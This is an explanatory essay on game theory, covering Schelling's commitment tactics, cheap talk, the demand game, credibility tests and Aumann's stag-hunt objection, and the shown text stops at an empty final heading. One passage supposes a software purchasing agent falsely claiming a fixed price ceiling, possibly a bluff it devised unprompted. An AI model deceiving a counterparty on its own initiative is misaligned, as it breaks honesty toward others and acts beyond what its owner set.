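# Costless claims of irrevocable commitment and why rational listeners discount them

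## Why it can pay to be bound, and to say so falsely

The game of chicken is a standard model of conflict in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two drivers race toward each other down the middle of a road. If only one swerves, that driver loses face and the other wins. If both swerve, neither wins and both live. If neither swerves, both die. Each driver wants to go straight only if the other will swerve, so the outcome depends on what each believes about the other.

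In *On Escalation* (1965), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a way to win the game of chicken. His skilful player gets into the car drunk, puts on very dark glasses and, once the car is at high speed, throws the steering wheel out of the window. He can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. The trick works only if the other driver is watching and doesn't throw out his own wheel at the same moment, two conditions that the Globe and Mail's *Who’s the chicken in Trump’s high-stakes game?* repeats from Kahn.

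The economist Thomas Schelling had already worked out the general principle in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956): a party can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of its own freedom to choose. In a later note, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, which he had not read. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice.

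His main example is the sale of a house. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for it but wants it for $16,000. He could say that $16,000 is his limit, but that is false, and the seller may well suspect so. Instead, he makes it true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would rather walk away. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

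A seller who has never heard of the bet will keep asking for $19,000, so the buyer gains nothing by binding himself. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, which reprinted the essay, Schelling (1960) explained that a commitment works only through what the other player expects. That player still has a choice to make, so a commitment does not win automatically, as crossing the line first wins a race. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* illustrates the same point. The Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, and plans to announce it a few days later, but the attack comes first.

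A binding commitment affects an opponent only through the news of it, so a party may be able to gain by announcing a commitment it has not made.

### Being bound, announcing an intention, claiming to be bound

Writers use the word "commitment" in several senses. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use an AI-enabled advantage to trample them, defines a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something later, and a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe. It uses a separate term, "foreclosure guarantee", for an act that removes the option to do otherwise. Schelling treats removing that option as central to commitment.

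Being bound is a fact about a party's situation, such as the wheel being gone or the bet being in force, regardless of what anyone says. A driver who announces an intention ("I will not swerve") is talking about the future, and still has a wheel and can reconsider. A commitment claim ("I have already thrown out my wheel") is about the present, so it is already true or false when the driver makes it, and the other driver's reaction cannot change that.

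Schelling wrote that when someone first binds himself and then reports it, the binding changes his incentives and the report is in effect a "warning", true information that he may find hard to convey believably. This is because someone who hasn't bound himself can say the same thing.

The difference between being bound and only saying so is easy to lose when everything arrives as text. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI models into game-theoretic scenarios, has one message template in which the other party states that it intends to take an action, and another in which the other party has entered into a binding legal agreement with significant penalties. These situations are very different within the story, but the model under test reads only a sentence in both cases. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents Lie* that models differ even in how they interpret a plain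 announcement, with some treating it as binding and others as mere talk.

### Cheap talk

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines cheap talk as messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Costless means sending the message does not in itself make the sender richer or poorer. Nonbinding means the sender can still do anything that was possible before. Nonverifiable means the other side cannot check the message.

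Cheap talk in this sense can still carry information. In Farrell and Rabin's first example, an employer has two jobs to fill, one demanding and one not, and an applicant knows which suits her. In the wrong job she would be bored or overwhelmed. She says which job fits her, and the employer believes her because a lie would hurt them both. Whether a listener should believe such a claim depends on whether the speaker would want to make it even if it were false.

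Some claims to be bound are more than cheap talk. Schelling's house buyer might declare his limit so publicly that paying a dollar more would ruin his reputation as a bargainer. The declaration itself binds him if the seller understands this and the final price is sure to become known. Schelling also imagined a society in which everyone accepts the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so the first person to say "$16,000, cross my heart" wins. He added that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves like this in the real world, and that most of the available methods are ambiguous or unreliable.

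He then varied the story so that only members of a certain cult feel bound by the oath. If everyone knows who belongs, the members have the advantage because only they can commit themselves. The problem of the costless commitment claim arises when membership is unknown, because anyone can pronounce the oath and the listener cannot tell whom it binds.

The speaker says it is bound, and the listener must decide whether to yield. A speaker is bound if it cannot back down and free if it can, but the listener cannot see which it is facing. Before the speaker says anything, the listener assigns a prior probability *p* to the speaker being bound.

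Analysts solve such a situation by looking for an equilibrium, a pattern of behavior in which nobody would do better by changing course alone. With hidden facts and messages, an equilibrium must meet three conditions, which Sobel (2007) lists in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*. Each kind of speaker sends the message that serves it best, given how the listener will respond. The listener responds in the way that serves it best, given what it believes after hearing the message. Those beliefs follow from the prior and the speakers' actual habits by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Under this third condition, a listener who knows that free speakers often claim to be bound has to take that into account.

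### The demand game

In a small game with made-up numbers, a speaker demands the larger share of something, and a listener yields or refuses. If the listener yields, the speaker gets 3 and the listener gets 1. If the listener refuses a free speaker, the speaker backs down and each gets 2. If the listener refuses a bound speaker, the conflict goes ahead and each gets 0.

| What happens | Speaker gets | Listener gets |
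|---|---|---|
| Listener yields | 3 | 1 |
| Listener refuses, speaker is free | 2 | 2 |
| Listener refuses, speaker is bound | 0 | 0 |

Unlike in chicken, only the speaker in this game might be irrevocably committed, and the listener moves last. Yielding gives the listener 1 for certain. Refusing gives 2 with probability 1 − *p* and 0 with probability *p*, an average of 2(1 − *p*). Yielding is better when 1 > 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/2. The listener is indifferent at exactly 1/2 and should refuse below it.

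The threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose the conflict leaves each side with −8 instead of 0. Refusing then averages 2(1 − *p*) − 8*p*, and the listener should yield once *p* reaches 1/10. If the conflict leaves each side with −98, the threshold falls to 1/100. The listener needs less belief in the claim to yield when the conflict would be worse, which is one reason such claims are worth making in disputes over war even when hardly anyone finds them convincing. A larger gain from refusing a free speaker raises the threshold. If that gain were 5 instead of 2, and the conflict again left both sides with 0, the listener should hold out until *p* reached 4/5.

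Some speakers don't need to claim commitment because *p* already starts above the threshold. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, observed that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had stayed up all night calculating whether this was the right policy. People expect a country to defend its own soil. Going to war with Germany over Poland was a different kind of decision, and a threat to do so needs help to be persuasive. Commitment claims are more interesting when *p* starts below the threshold, so that a listener who hears nothing will refuse.

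In those cases, a speaker can gain more by falsely claiming to be bound than by really binding itself. Let *q* be the chance that the listener yields on hearing the claim. A speaker that stays free and keeps quiet meets a refusal and gets 2. A speaker that truly binds itself and says so gets 3 if the listener yields and 0 if not, an average of 3*q*, which beats silence only if *q* is above 2/3. A free speaker that makes the same claim gets 3 if the listener yields and 2 if not, an average of 2 + *q*. The false claim therefore beats silence whenever there is any chance that the listener will yield, and it beats real binding unless the listener is certain to yield.

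The liar claims to have thrown away the steering wheel but has kept it under the seat. If the other driver swerves, the liar wins just as the honest driver does. If the other driver keeps coming, the liar retrieves the wheel and swerves.

Schelling recommended really binding oneself because the truth is usually easier to prove than a falsehood. The buyer with a real bet can produce the contract. In cheap talk, bound speakers have no proof to show, so they lose this advantage over unbound ones. Many people are bound anyway, by a law or an employer's instructions rather than by choice.

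### Wages, diplomacy and purchasing software

In one of Schelling's examples, a union wants $2 an hour and expects management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, union officials persuade the members that the company could pay $2, and even that any negotiator who comes back with much less is incompetent. If this works, the officials can no longer accept less, because they have lost control of the members or would lose their posts. Management then faces a strike that the union itself cannot prevent. Schelling called this only a plausible purpose, because an observer can seldom tell whether the tactic is calculated or accidental. A negotiator can also skip the persuasion and simply tell management that the members would throw out anyone who signed for less than $2. Management cannot poll the members, so it has to guess whether this is true.

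In diplomacy, a government has a solid commitment when it negotiates under a law fixing its position and everyone can see that the legislature will not meet again in time to change it. The other side can read the statute. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that if the West sent in tanks, the tanks would burn and "our rockets will fly automatically", a remark Athenarium quotes from *Arms and Influence*. "Automatically" meant that the response was already out of his hands. That may have been true, but the West had nothing like a statute to check, and he could have said the same thing if he had meant to decide on the day. American presidents have wanted the same effect. The Los Angeles Times' *Chicken Is a Madman’s Game* (1991) used Schelling's image of two dynamite trucks meeting on a road wide enough for one, and described President Bush as trying to convince Saddam Hussein that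 the American truck had no brakes.

The third setting is newer, though Schelling described its structure. In his example, a buyer's agent has a board of directors that has authorized at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows all this, the agent wins. Suppose the agent is instead purchasing software. It tells a supplier that its owner has set a ceiling of $16,000, that it cannot exceed the ceiling, and that nobody will review the setting before the offer lapses. The supplier sees only this message. It may be true, or the ceiling may be $20,000 and the message a bargaining tactic that the owner requested or the software came up with unprompted.

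In all three settings, the listener needs to know how often free speakers make the same claim. Suppose 20 of every 100 speakers in the demand game are bound, so that *p* is 1/5 and a listener who hears nothing refuses. Suppose also that all 20 say they are bound. If all 80 free speakers say so too, the claim comes from a bound speaker 20 times in 100, and the listener should still refuse. If only 20 free speakers say it, the figure is 20 in 40, which is exactly the threshold. If only 10 do, it is 20 in 30, and the listener should yield.

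The claim therefore changes *p* only to the extent that free speakers refrain from making it. In this game they have no reason to refrain, because a failed bluff leaves them with the same payoff of 2 as silence. To move a listener past the threshold, something would have to deter enough free speakers from making the claim.

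## Why bound and free speakers end up saying the same thing

In the demand game, a message that makes the listener yield with probability *q* is worth 2 + *q* on average to a free speaker and 3*q* to a bound one, whatever its wording. Both averages rise with *q*, so both kinds of speaker prefer the message most likely to make the listener yield.

Now suppose the listener yields to "I am bound" six times in ten and to silence twice in ten. The free speaker expects a payoff of 2.6 from making the claim and 2.2 from silence, and the bound speaker expects 1.8 and 0.6, so both make the claim. The same reasoning applies to any two messages, including "I really am bound, and I know everyone says so." If the listener yields to one more often than the other, nobody sends the weaker one. In equilibrium, therefore, the listener responds the same way to every message that speakers actually send.

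Bayes's rule determines that response, because the listener's beliefs after the various messages, weighted by how often it hears each, must average to the prior *p*. If *p* is below 1/2, at least one message leaves the listener's belief below 1/2, and the listener refuses after hearing it. Since the listener treats all messages alike, it refuses after all of them. If *p* is above 1/2, it always yields, by the same reasoning.

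The claim could still carry a little information, as long as that information doesn't change the listener's decision. Suppose *p* is 0.1 and the listener always refuses. Free speakers then gain nothing by making the claim, and some may not bother. If all 10 bound speakers in 100 make it but only 30 of the 90 free ones do, 10 of the 40 claims come from bound speakers, and the listener still refuses. This lasts only while free speakers are certain that the claim is useless. Once they see any chance of success, all 90 make it, and hearing it leaves the listener's belief at 0.1.

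Bound speakers want the concession more, since it is worth 3 to them and only 1 to free speakers. If making the claim cost 2, only bound speakers would make it. When the claim costs nothing, a bound speaker has no way to show how much more it values the concession.

### The cost of disbelieving true claims

At *p* = 0.1, yielding gives the listener 1 and refusing gives it 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so it refuses whatever the speaker says. In 90 encounters out of 100, the speaker backs down and each side gets 2. In the other ten, the speaker was telling the truth, the listener didn't believe it, and each side gets 0. Refusing is still the right choice, because the listener cannot pick out those ten encounters and yielding in all 100 would give it less.

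If the listener could see which speakers were bound, it would yield to those ten, and in each of those encounters the speaker would get 3 and the listener 1. The listener's average would rise from 1.8 to 1.9 and the speakers' average from 1.8 to 2.1. Free speakers would get 2 either way. Their willingness to make the same claim causes the loss, but only bound speakers and the listeners who meet them bear it.

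Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, observed that a speaker sometimes does worse than it would if it could commit itself to telling the truth. This happens in the demand game, where a speaker who doesn't yet know whether it will be bound would like to sign an enforceable promise of honesty, because it expects 2.1 with such a promise instead of 1.8. Without enforcement the promise is worthless, since a free speaker whom the listener trusted would get 3 by lying and 2 by keeping its word.

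Higher stakes make the loss worse. Suppose conflict leaves each side with −8 and only one speaker in twenty is bound. Refusing gives the listener 2 × 0.95 − 8 × 0.05 = 1.5 on average, which is still more than the 1 it gets by giving in. It is therefore right to refuse, even though one encounter in twenty then ends in conflict after a truthful warning. Knowing who was bound would be worth 0.45 per encounter to the listener, compared with 0.1 in the milder game.

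At *p* = 0.6 the listener yields, because refusing would give it only 0.8. It would also yield to silence or an irrelevant remark. There are no conflicts, but the 40 in every 100 speakers who are free get 3 when they would have settled for 2. An observer would see a concession follow every claim and could easily conclude that the claim works. To test that, they would need to see what the listener does when the speaker says nothing.

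### When a listener can believe a speaker

With one change, Farrell and Rabin's example of the applicant whom an employer can safely believe becomes a case like the demand game. The applicant, Sally, has high or low ability, and the employer, Rayco, considers these equally likely. Each cell of the table gives Sally's payoff and then Rayco's.

| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
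| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low, in the original example | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Low, if she wants the demanding job anyway | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

In Farrell and Rabin's second example, Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor performance. She therefore claims high ability either way, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Rayco gets 1.5 on average if it offers her the undemanding job and 0.5 if it offers the demanding one, so it offers the undemanding one. If Sally does have high ability, she and Rayco both get 0, although both would have done better if Rayco had believed her.

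The two examples differ only in the payoff a low-ability Sally gets from the job she shouldn't have. The matching change in the demand game would be to make the free speaker prefer being refused to winning. In general, according to Sobel's lecture slides, cheap talk can mean something only if different kinds of speaker want different things from the listener.

Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, proved a version that covers the demand game. Their Proposition 10 concerns a listener with exactly two possible actions. If every kind of speaker wants the listener to take the same action, whatever the speaker plans to do, then no equilibrium involves communication, meaning that the listener behaves the same way after every message in use. The proof follows the reasoning above. If one message made the preferred action more likely, anyone sending a different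 message could switch to it, leave the rest of their plan unchanged and do better.

Their main example shows how easily communication can fail. Two firms are deciding whether to invest in new software, which earns each firm 100 if both invest and nothing otherwise. Firm 2's cost of investing is 90. Firm 1's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and at 110 it will never invest. Without further information, firm 2 stays out because its expected profit from investing is at most 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10.

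Suppose each firm also loses 1 whenever the other invests. A high-cost firm 1 then wants firm 2 to stay out, so it admits it won't invest. Firm 2 can therefore believe firm 1 when it announces low costs, and both invest. If each firm instead gains 1 from the other's investment, a high-cost firm 1 wants firm 2 to invest even though it won't invest itself, so it claims to have low costs. Firm 2 stops believing the announcement and neither firm invests, even though joint investment is now worth more to both.

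Neither side of the demand game wants the conflict, and when the speaker is bound, both would rather the listener yielded. This shared interest is not enough to make talk informative. Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025) showed in *When Can Communication Be Informative?* that when the listener has two actions, talk can inform only if both sides prefer the first action in one situation and the second in another. In the demand game, there is no situation in which both sides prefer a refusal. The result depends only on how each side ranks the outcomes, and it holds for any prior that leaves both kinds of speaker possible. Making the conflict worse therefore doesn't make the claim more informative, but only lowers the threshold at which the listener gives in without being told anything.

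### Listeners with more than two options

Proposition 10 depends on the listener having only two actions. Baliga and Morris construct a case with three actions in which every kind of speaker ranks the actions in the same order, yet talk still conveys information. They call this kind of communication "very fragile".

Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from an MIT game theory course, gives a simpler case. The hidden fact is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The listener chooses 0, 1 or 2, and the speaker always wants the highest number. The listener gains 1/3 by matching the fact, loses 1 by choosing the wrong positive number, and gets nothing from 0. It therefore chooses 1 or 2 only if it is at least three-quarters sure that number is right, and without any talk it chooses 0.

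Suppose the speaker always says "2" when the fact is 2, and says "2" one time in three when the fact is 1. A listener who hears "1" knows the fact is 1 and chooses 1. A listener who hears "2" is exactly three-quarters sure that the fact is 2, so it is indifferent between choosing 0 and 2 and can toss a coin. The speaker averages 1 from either message, so it has no reason to change what it says. Both sides do better than they would without talking.

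This works only because the speaker is exactly indifferent between a sure 1 and a coin toss between 0 and 2, yet chooses its message according to a fact it does not care about. If the speaker had a slight taste for gambling, that taste would determine its message, and the message would reveal the taste instead of the fact. Diehl and Kuzmics (2014), in *The (non-)robustness of influential cheap talk equilibria*, examined a related class of games in which the speaker's preferences don't depend on the hidden fact. They found that only equilibria with meaningless messages survive any small uncertainty about those preferences. *Robust Communication* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion. However, *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) identifies equilibria in games with two possible facts that survive if the speaker's preferences depend slightly on which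 fact is true.

Commitment claims also tend to remove the middle option that these exceptions depend on. Schelling's house buyer tells the seller to take $16,000 or lose the sale. If the buyer really is bound, a counteroffer of $17,500 loses the sale just as a refusal would.

A speaker with several demands has more opportunities to speak honestly. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who earns the same from either of two goods tells a buyer which is better, and the buyer believes it, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, suppose a union's members would strike over either pay or hours, but not both, and management has already decided to concede one of them. The union can credibly say which, because a lie would win it the wrong concession. It can't convince management in the same way that its members would strike at all.

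### Degrees of resolve

Commitment is often a matter of degree. A union, for example, may be able to hold out for anywhere from a week to a year. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model for private information that comes in degrees, and in that model cheap talk can convey some information.

In its simplest version, applied here to a conflict, the speaker's resolve *t* is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The listener chooses how much to concede. It wants to concede exactly *t*, just enough to settle the matter, while the speaker wants *t* + *b*, where *b* is the speaker's bias and both sides know it. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual concession and the one it wanted. Unlike the free speaker in the demand game, a speaker with little resolve wants only somewhat more than it needs. This would fit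 a union that wants a generous raise but not one that would bankrupt the company.

Precise claims fail even here. If the listener took every number at face value, the speaker would add *b* to the truth. If the listener subtracted *b* to correct for this, the speaker would add 2*b*. Farrell and Rabin point out that this escalation assumes a message must be precise to be meaningful. If the listener recognizes only a few broad categories, claiming the next one up may get the speaker more than it wants. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium, the range of possible values is divided into intervals and the speaker reveals only which interval contains the true value. Their existence theorem is correct, although Kono and Kandori (2021) found and fixed errors in its proof.

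Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out the arithmetic. A listener who knows only the interval concedes its midpoint. A speaker on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between their midpoints, or speakers just to one side of it would switch. Its ideal concession, the boundary plus *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With *N* intervals that add up to 1, the shortest has length

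(1 − 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*) / *N*,

which is positive only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. Two messages are therefore possible if *b* is below 1/4, three if it is below 1/12 and four if it is below 1/24.

When *b* = 0.1, two messages are possible because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is below 1, but three are not because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. The intervals have lengths 0.3 and 0.7, so the speaker can say either "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the listener concedes 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both concessions. A speaker at 0.2 would like 0.3, so they do better by admitting low resolve and getting 0.15 than by claiming high resolve and getting 0.65. Even two messages reduce the listener's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031.

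The strongest claim that the listener can believe at this level of bias is "above 0.3". A speaker at 0.95 cannot distinguish itself from one at 0.35, because the speaker at 0.35 would also send any message that did so. Speakers can credibly admit to weakness, but the message for high resolve covers most of the range. Once *b* reaches 1/4, the lower interval disappears, and the listener ignores every message and concedes 0.5. Free speakers in the demand game have an even stronger reason to exaggerate, because they want the largest possible concession however little they need it.

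Bias can also change with circumstances. In Jain and Roy's main example, a regional manager who likes running a large division advises headquarters on how much capacity to build. Good news about demand widens the gap between what the manager and headquarters want, so the manager's account of local conditions becomes less credible as the outlook improves. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) found that language models in the speaker's role typically announced the true value plus their bias, which reveals far more than any equilibrium allows.

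### Babbling and shared language

Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, even when both sides want the same thing. If the listener ignores all messages, the speaker may as well talk at random, and if the speaker talks at random, the listener has no reason to pay attention. In the original job example, Rayco could ignore Sally and give her the undemanding job every time, and neither would gain by changing strategy alone.

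The usual methods for eliminating implausible equilibria don't help. As Crawford explained, they compare what different messages would cost the sender, and cheap-talk messages all cost the same. The ordinary meanings of words also don't matter in standard theory. Farrell and Rabin note that Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as Rayco understood the code.

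Farrell and Rabin regard babbling in the original job example as absurd. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In their view, cheap talk can fail because listeners doubt it, but not because they don't understand it. When Sally says that her ability is high, Rayco understands her and can find no motive for lying, so it could ignore her only by treating plain English as meaningless.

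Farrell's *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993) turned this into a formal test called neologism-proofness. A neologism is a message that has a clear literal meaning but that nobody sends in the equilibrium being tested. According to Lai and Lim's *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* (2018), a neologism meaning "I am one of these kinds of speaker" is credible exactly when every kind it names would strictly gain if the listener believed it, and no other kind would. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible neologism exists.

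The babbling equilibrium in the original job example fails the test. If Rayco believed the message "my ability is high", a high-ability Sally would get 2 instead of 0, while a low-ability Sally would get 0 instead of 1. Only a high-ability Sally gains from being believed, so the message is credible and breaks the equilibrium.

In the demand game at *p* = 0.1, by contrast, the equilibrium in which the listener refuses everyone passes the test. If a speaker invented a new way of saying "I am bound", the listener would understand it but ignore it, because a free speaker would gain from being believed (3 instead of 2), as would a bound speaker (3 instead of 0). Nobody gains by saying "I am free", because the listener still refuses. "I won't say which I am" leaves the listener at the prior, so it refuses again. At *p* = 0.6 every speaker already gets 3, so no new message could improve on that.

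In some games, no equilibrium passes the test of neologism-proofness. Lai and Lim note that the version of Crawford and Sobel's model described above is one of them. Still, the test seems to capture something about how people talk. Lai and Lim had subjects play 20 rounds of games in which the sender was one of two types. In one game, both types did better if the receiver didn't know which they were, so a message declining to reveal the type would be credible and would undermine full honesty. In another, only one type preferred that the receiver not know. Subjects revealed their types more often in equilibria that passed the test, and senders departed from honesty in roughly the way it predicts.

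A shared language can even lead speakers with different plans to say the same thing. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, assumed that listeners may follow a message or ignore it but never reverse its meaning. She applied this to an investment game in which the speaker wants the listener to invest, whether or not the speaker plans to. Saying "invest" can then only help the speaker, so every speaker says it and the listener learns nothing from it.

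The same reasoning applies to the demand game. If a listener might take "I am bound" literally and will never take it to mean the opposite, making the claim can help either kind of speaker without hurting them. Both kinds therefore make it, so the listener's belief stays at *p*.

### What silence means when everyone makes the claim

If every speaker claims to be bound, the listener never hears silence, and Bayes's rule doesn't determine what to believe about a speaker who stays silent. This hardly matters at *p* = 0.1, because the listener has to refuse silent speakers too, or every speaker would stay silent.

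At *p* = 0.6 two customs are possible. The listener might yield to silent speakers as well, because most speakers are bound. Or it might refuse, reasoning that anyone who leaves out a costless and useful sentence probably has no commitment to report. Under the second custom, speakers gain nothing from the claim beyond what the prior already gave them, but omitting it lowers a free speaker's payoff from 3 to 2 and a bound speaker's from 3 to 0.

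In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and Rayco can hire her for either task or as a well-paid manager who will choose between them. She would rather be the manager whichever task is right, so she keeps the answer to herself. Her silence need not look suspicious, and Rayco can't infer the right task from it, because she would stay silent in either case.

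In the demand game, neither kind of speaker has a reason to prefer silence, so even a few scrupulous people can make silence informative. Suppose 60 speakers in 100 are bound and two of the 40 free speakers won't lie. The other 98 claim to be bound. A listener who hears the claim raises the probability that the speaker is bound from 60% to about 61%, while one who hears nothing can be sure the speaker is free. If only 10 in 100 are bound and two free speakers again stay silent, hearing the claim raises the probability from 10% to about 10.2%.

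## Announcing what one will do: two tests of credibility

A driver who announces "I will stand firm" still has to choose whether to do so. If both drivers must act at the same moment, a driver who expects the other to swerve has a good reason to keep going. The listener's belief can therefore make the announcement come true, but it can't make a false claim to be bound true.

In an example from Farrell and Rabin, Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants, and they are about to drive off in separate cars. Susan names the restaurant she is going to. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. Her announcement is therefore self-committing, which means that the speaker has a reason to carry it out if the listener believes it. It is also self-signaling, which means that she wants him to believe it only if it is true, because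 she has no wish to send him to one restaurant while she eats at another.

Only self-signaling matters for a claim about a hidden fact, such as a job applicant's ability, because an employer's belief cannot make the applicant more able. Likewise, a listener's belief in the claim "I am bound" cannot bind the speaker, so only self-signaling matters for that claim too.

Baliga and Morris write both conditions as inequalities. Player 1 is the speaker and player 2 the listener. The speaker's payoff is *g*₁(*a*₁, *a*₂) when the speaker takes action *a*₁ and the listener takes action *a*₂, and *b*₂(*a*₁) is the listener's best response to *a*₁. The action *a*₁ is self-committing if

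*g*₁(*a*₁, *b*₂(*a*₁)) > *g*₁(*a*₁′, *b*₂(*a*₁)) for every other action *a*₁′.

Here the listener's response stays fixed while the speaker considers other actions. The condition holds exactly when *a*₁ and the listener's response form a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that either player would do worse by changing only their own action.

Self-signaling is harder to define for a single statement, because a speaker's wish to have it believed depends on how the listener would take the alternatives. Baliga and Morris therefore define it for a whole game, which is self-signaling for the speaker if

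*g*₁(*a*₁, *b*₂(*a*₁)) > *g*₁(*a*₁, *a*₂) for every *a*₁ and every *a*₂ other than *b*₂(*a*₁).

This test instead holds the speaker's action fixed and varies the listener's. To pass, the speaker must want the listener to respond as if the listener knew what the speaker intends to do, whatever that is.

### Battle of the sexes, chicken and the stag hunt

In the tables below, both players act at once, and each cell gives the speaker's payoff and then the listener's.

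In the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. Each stands firm by going to their own favorite or yields by going to the other's.

| Battle of the sexes | Listener stands firm | Listener yields |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker stands firm | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Speaker yields | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The announcement "I will stand firm" is self-committing because a listener who believes it yields, and the speaker then gets 2 by standing firm and 0 by yielding. It is also self-signaling, because a speaker who planned to yield would want the listener to stand firm. If both yield, each spends the evening alone at the event they like less.

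The next table shows a game of chicken with the demand game's payoffs. In the demand game, the listener could only accept or refuse the speaker's demand. In chicken, the listener can also demand the larger share for itself, so a speaker who yields to a firm listener gets 1.

| Chicken | Listener stands firm | Listener yields |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker stands firm | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Speaker yields | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

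"I will stand firm" is still self-committing, since a speaker who expects the listener to yield gets 3 by standing firm and 2 by yielding. But it is not self-signaling, because a speaker who means to yield also wants the listener to believe it. That speaker gets 2 if the listener yields and only 1 if the listener stands firm. The announcement would be self-signaling if both yielding gave the speaker less than 1, because a speaker planning to yield would then prefer a firm listener, as in the battle of the sexes.

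In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together. Either can hunt rabbits alone, and does slightly better if the other is not hunting them too.

| Stag hunt | Listener hunts stag | Listener hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Speaker hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

"I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 9 by joining in and 8 by hunting rabbits. It is not self-signaling, because a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits gets 8 if his partner hunts stag and 7 otherwise, so he wants his partner to believe him anyway. Baliga and Morris give bank runs as another example. A depositor who says he will leave his money in wants the others to do the same, whatever he plans to do himself.

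### When the speaker can wait for the answer

In chicken, the speaker has to act before it knows whether its announcement has worked. Let *r* be the probability it assigns to the listener yielding. Standing firm is worth 3*r* on average, and yielding is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + *r*, so standing firm is better when *r* is above 1/2. A speaker that is confident of being believed will therefore stand firm, as it announced, even though nothing binds it.

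The original demand game works differently because the moves come in sequence. The listener answers first, and a free speaker then decides whether to go through with the conflict. If the listener has refused, the speaker gets 0 from conflict and 2 from backing down, so it backs down, however sincerely it spoke. If the listener has yielded, the speaker has no threat to carry out. The announcement concerns what the speaker would do after a refusal, but only a listener who wasn't convinced refuses, so being believed never gives the speaker a reason to carry out the threat.

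Whether "we will strike" is credible depends partly on whether the union must act before management replies. If it must, it has reason to go ahead when it expects management to give in during the first hours. A union that can wait for the reply loses that reason once management refuses, and will then strike only if striking is better than settling or if it cannot stop its members. Its announcement can influence management only by making one of those conditions seem more likely, so it is a claim about something management cannot observe.

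### Aumann's objection

In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann used the stag hunt to argue that an announcement which is only self-committing should have no effect. Farrell and Rabin call the hunters Artemis and Calliope, and suppose that Artemis says she will hunt stag. She would say this even if she planned to hunt rabbits, because she would then get 8 if Calliope hunted stag and only 7 if Calliope hunted rabbits. Calliope therefore learns only that Artemis wants her to hunt stag, which she could already see from the payoffs.

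Baliga and Morris point out that Artemis may plan to hunt rabbits because she thinks Calliope will probably ignore her announcement. With these payoffs, Artemis should hunt stag only if she is more than 7/8 sure that Calliope will. Suppose announcing "stag" would raise the chance that Calliope hunts stag from 1/10 to 1/2. Hunting rabbits is worth 7.1 to Artemis without the announcement and 7.5 with it, while hunting stag after the announcement is worth only 4.5, so she says "stag" and hunts rabbits.

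The same can happen in chicken. If announcing "I will stand firm" raises the chance that the listener yields from 1/5 to 2/5, a speaker who yields gets 1.4 on average instead of 1.2. A speaker who stands firm after the announcement gets only 1.2. The speaker therefore does best to make the announcement and then yield, even though the listener will probably stand firm.

Farrell and Rabin thought this argument had merit but suspected that talk would still help the hunters considerably in coordinating on the stag. They compared the hunters' talk to a firm's proposal that it and a competitor both cut output. If each firm would return to full production once the other cheated, the proposal can be self-committing, but a firm that intends to cheat immediately would also make it. By Aumann's reasoning, such talk should be harmless. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages it, and Farrell and Rabin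 thought that experiments and common sense generally supported the law.

Farrell suggested in 1988 that the order of events might matter. He found Aumann's criticism compelling when Artemis chooses her action before her message. If she speaks first and decides afterwards, he thought the case was "rather unclear", since she might speak hoping to be believed and then find that keeping her word was her best move.

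### Testing the objection

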